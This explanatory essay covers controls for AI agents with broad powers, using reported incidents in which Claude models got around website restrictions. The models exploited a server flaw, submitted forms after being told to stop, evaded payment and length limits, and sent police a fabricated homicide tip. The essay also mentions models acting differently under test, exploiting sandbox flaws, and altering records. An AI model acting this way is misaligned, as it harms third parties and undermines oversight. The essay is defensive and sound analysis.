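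When a job requires giving an agent broad powers, deterministic controls can still make its mistakes reversible. The owner can keep deleted files for a month, hold large payments for a day and save a copy before any mass change, without having to predict what the agent will get wrong. These controls can't undo a leak, so an agent with broad powers over files still needs strict limits on where it can send them.

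### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts the actions into four categories. The table combines these categories with details from Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

| Obstacle or restriction | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A university's public analysis tool returned an error | Used a basic software flaw to run commands on the server and finish the calculation |
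| Instructions to stop before the final step, or a practice copy of the form | Submitted sensitive forms on real websites |
| Data that required a token or a fee | Reached the data without paying |
| A length limit in the tool that fetches web pages | Used outside services to get around the limit |

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

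While carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached the department's crime centre. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

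Anthropic responded by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, The Tribune reports in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, and it is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. It also updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe behaviour. In a test, the detection tools blocked all of the reported cases, but Anthropic already knew about those cases.

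Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It reviewed those incidents and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another serious case, in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, so the rate should be much lower in an ordinary application.

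According to Anthropic's descriptions, no attacker steered the model in any of the October cases. Owners already had reason to distrust a model because it can make mistakes, but many of these actions weren't simple mistakes. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This weakens the assumption that accidents are random and will rarely hit an obscure gap, because a persistent model searches for gaps much as an attacker does. For example, a short address complied with the length limit but still defeated its purpose.

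Testers should therefore find out what an agent does when its ordinary work goes wrong. OWASP recommends testing tool errors and half-finished tasks. For example, a tester could withdraw a permission midway through a job and record what the agent tries next. The map should also include what the agent can do to other people's systems. Philadelphia's form was open to the public, so Claude could submit the tip without breaking any access rule.

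The incidents also provide some support for strict controls. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that models took advantage of several sandbox misconfigurations in recent internal evaluations. But in evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach unauthorized outside resources.

Sophos, a security company, also favours deterministic controls wherever possible, but it found encouraging signs in the models. Mythos 5 concluded that it was on the open internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. But Anthropic's newest internal model concluded that the target was real and stopped on its own.

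### Where the comparison with a user breaks down

A bank that treats its customers as untrusted relies on more than software. It knows who they are and can take them to court, and most of them want to avoid prison. Much of this protection is missing when the untrusted user is a model.

Nobody can fine or prosecute a model, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Philadelphia's police objected that an AI system had submitted an invented tip as though it came from a person with knowledge of the crime. The name field was blank, and the police learned where the tip came from only because Anthropic told them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties.

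Deterrence is also less dependable with a model than with an employee, who will usually comply if they know the rules and the penalty for breaking them. In simulations by Anthropic, models often behaved harmfully despite direct commands not to. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. People also behave better when they think someone is watching, but in a model this can make test results look better than its behaviour in use. The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on some of them. Even so, later case studies on Anthropic's research blog include agents that altered records or hid a code change. Logs should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them.

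Many financial checks rely on people working slowly. A dishonest employee might issue a few false refunds before the weekly accounts review, but an agent could issue hundreds in an hour. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the Philadelphia tip. For agents, hourly limits and automatic cut-offs make more sense than a weekly review. After its earlier incidents, Anthropic built classifiers, one of which blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

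Copies of the same model are likely to share the same weakness, so a fraudulent email that fools one will probably fool the others, whereas a human employee's colleague might become suspicious. Companies often prevent fraud by having one person request a payment and another approve it, but this offers little protection if copies of one model do both jobs and read the same email. Using two different models helps only somewhat, since Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models too.

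In other ways, a model is easier to control than a person, because its owner can impose restrictions and tests that few employees would accept. For example, the owner can remove the model's permission to make payments every time it opens a stranger's email, or repeat the same attempted fraud against it 300 times to measure how often the fraud succeeds.
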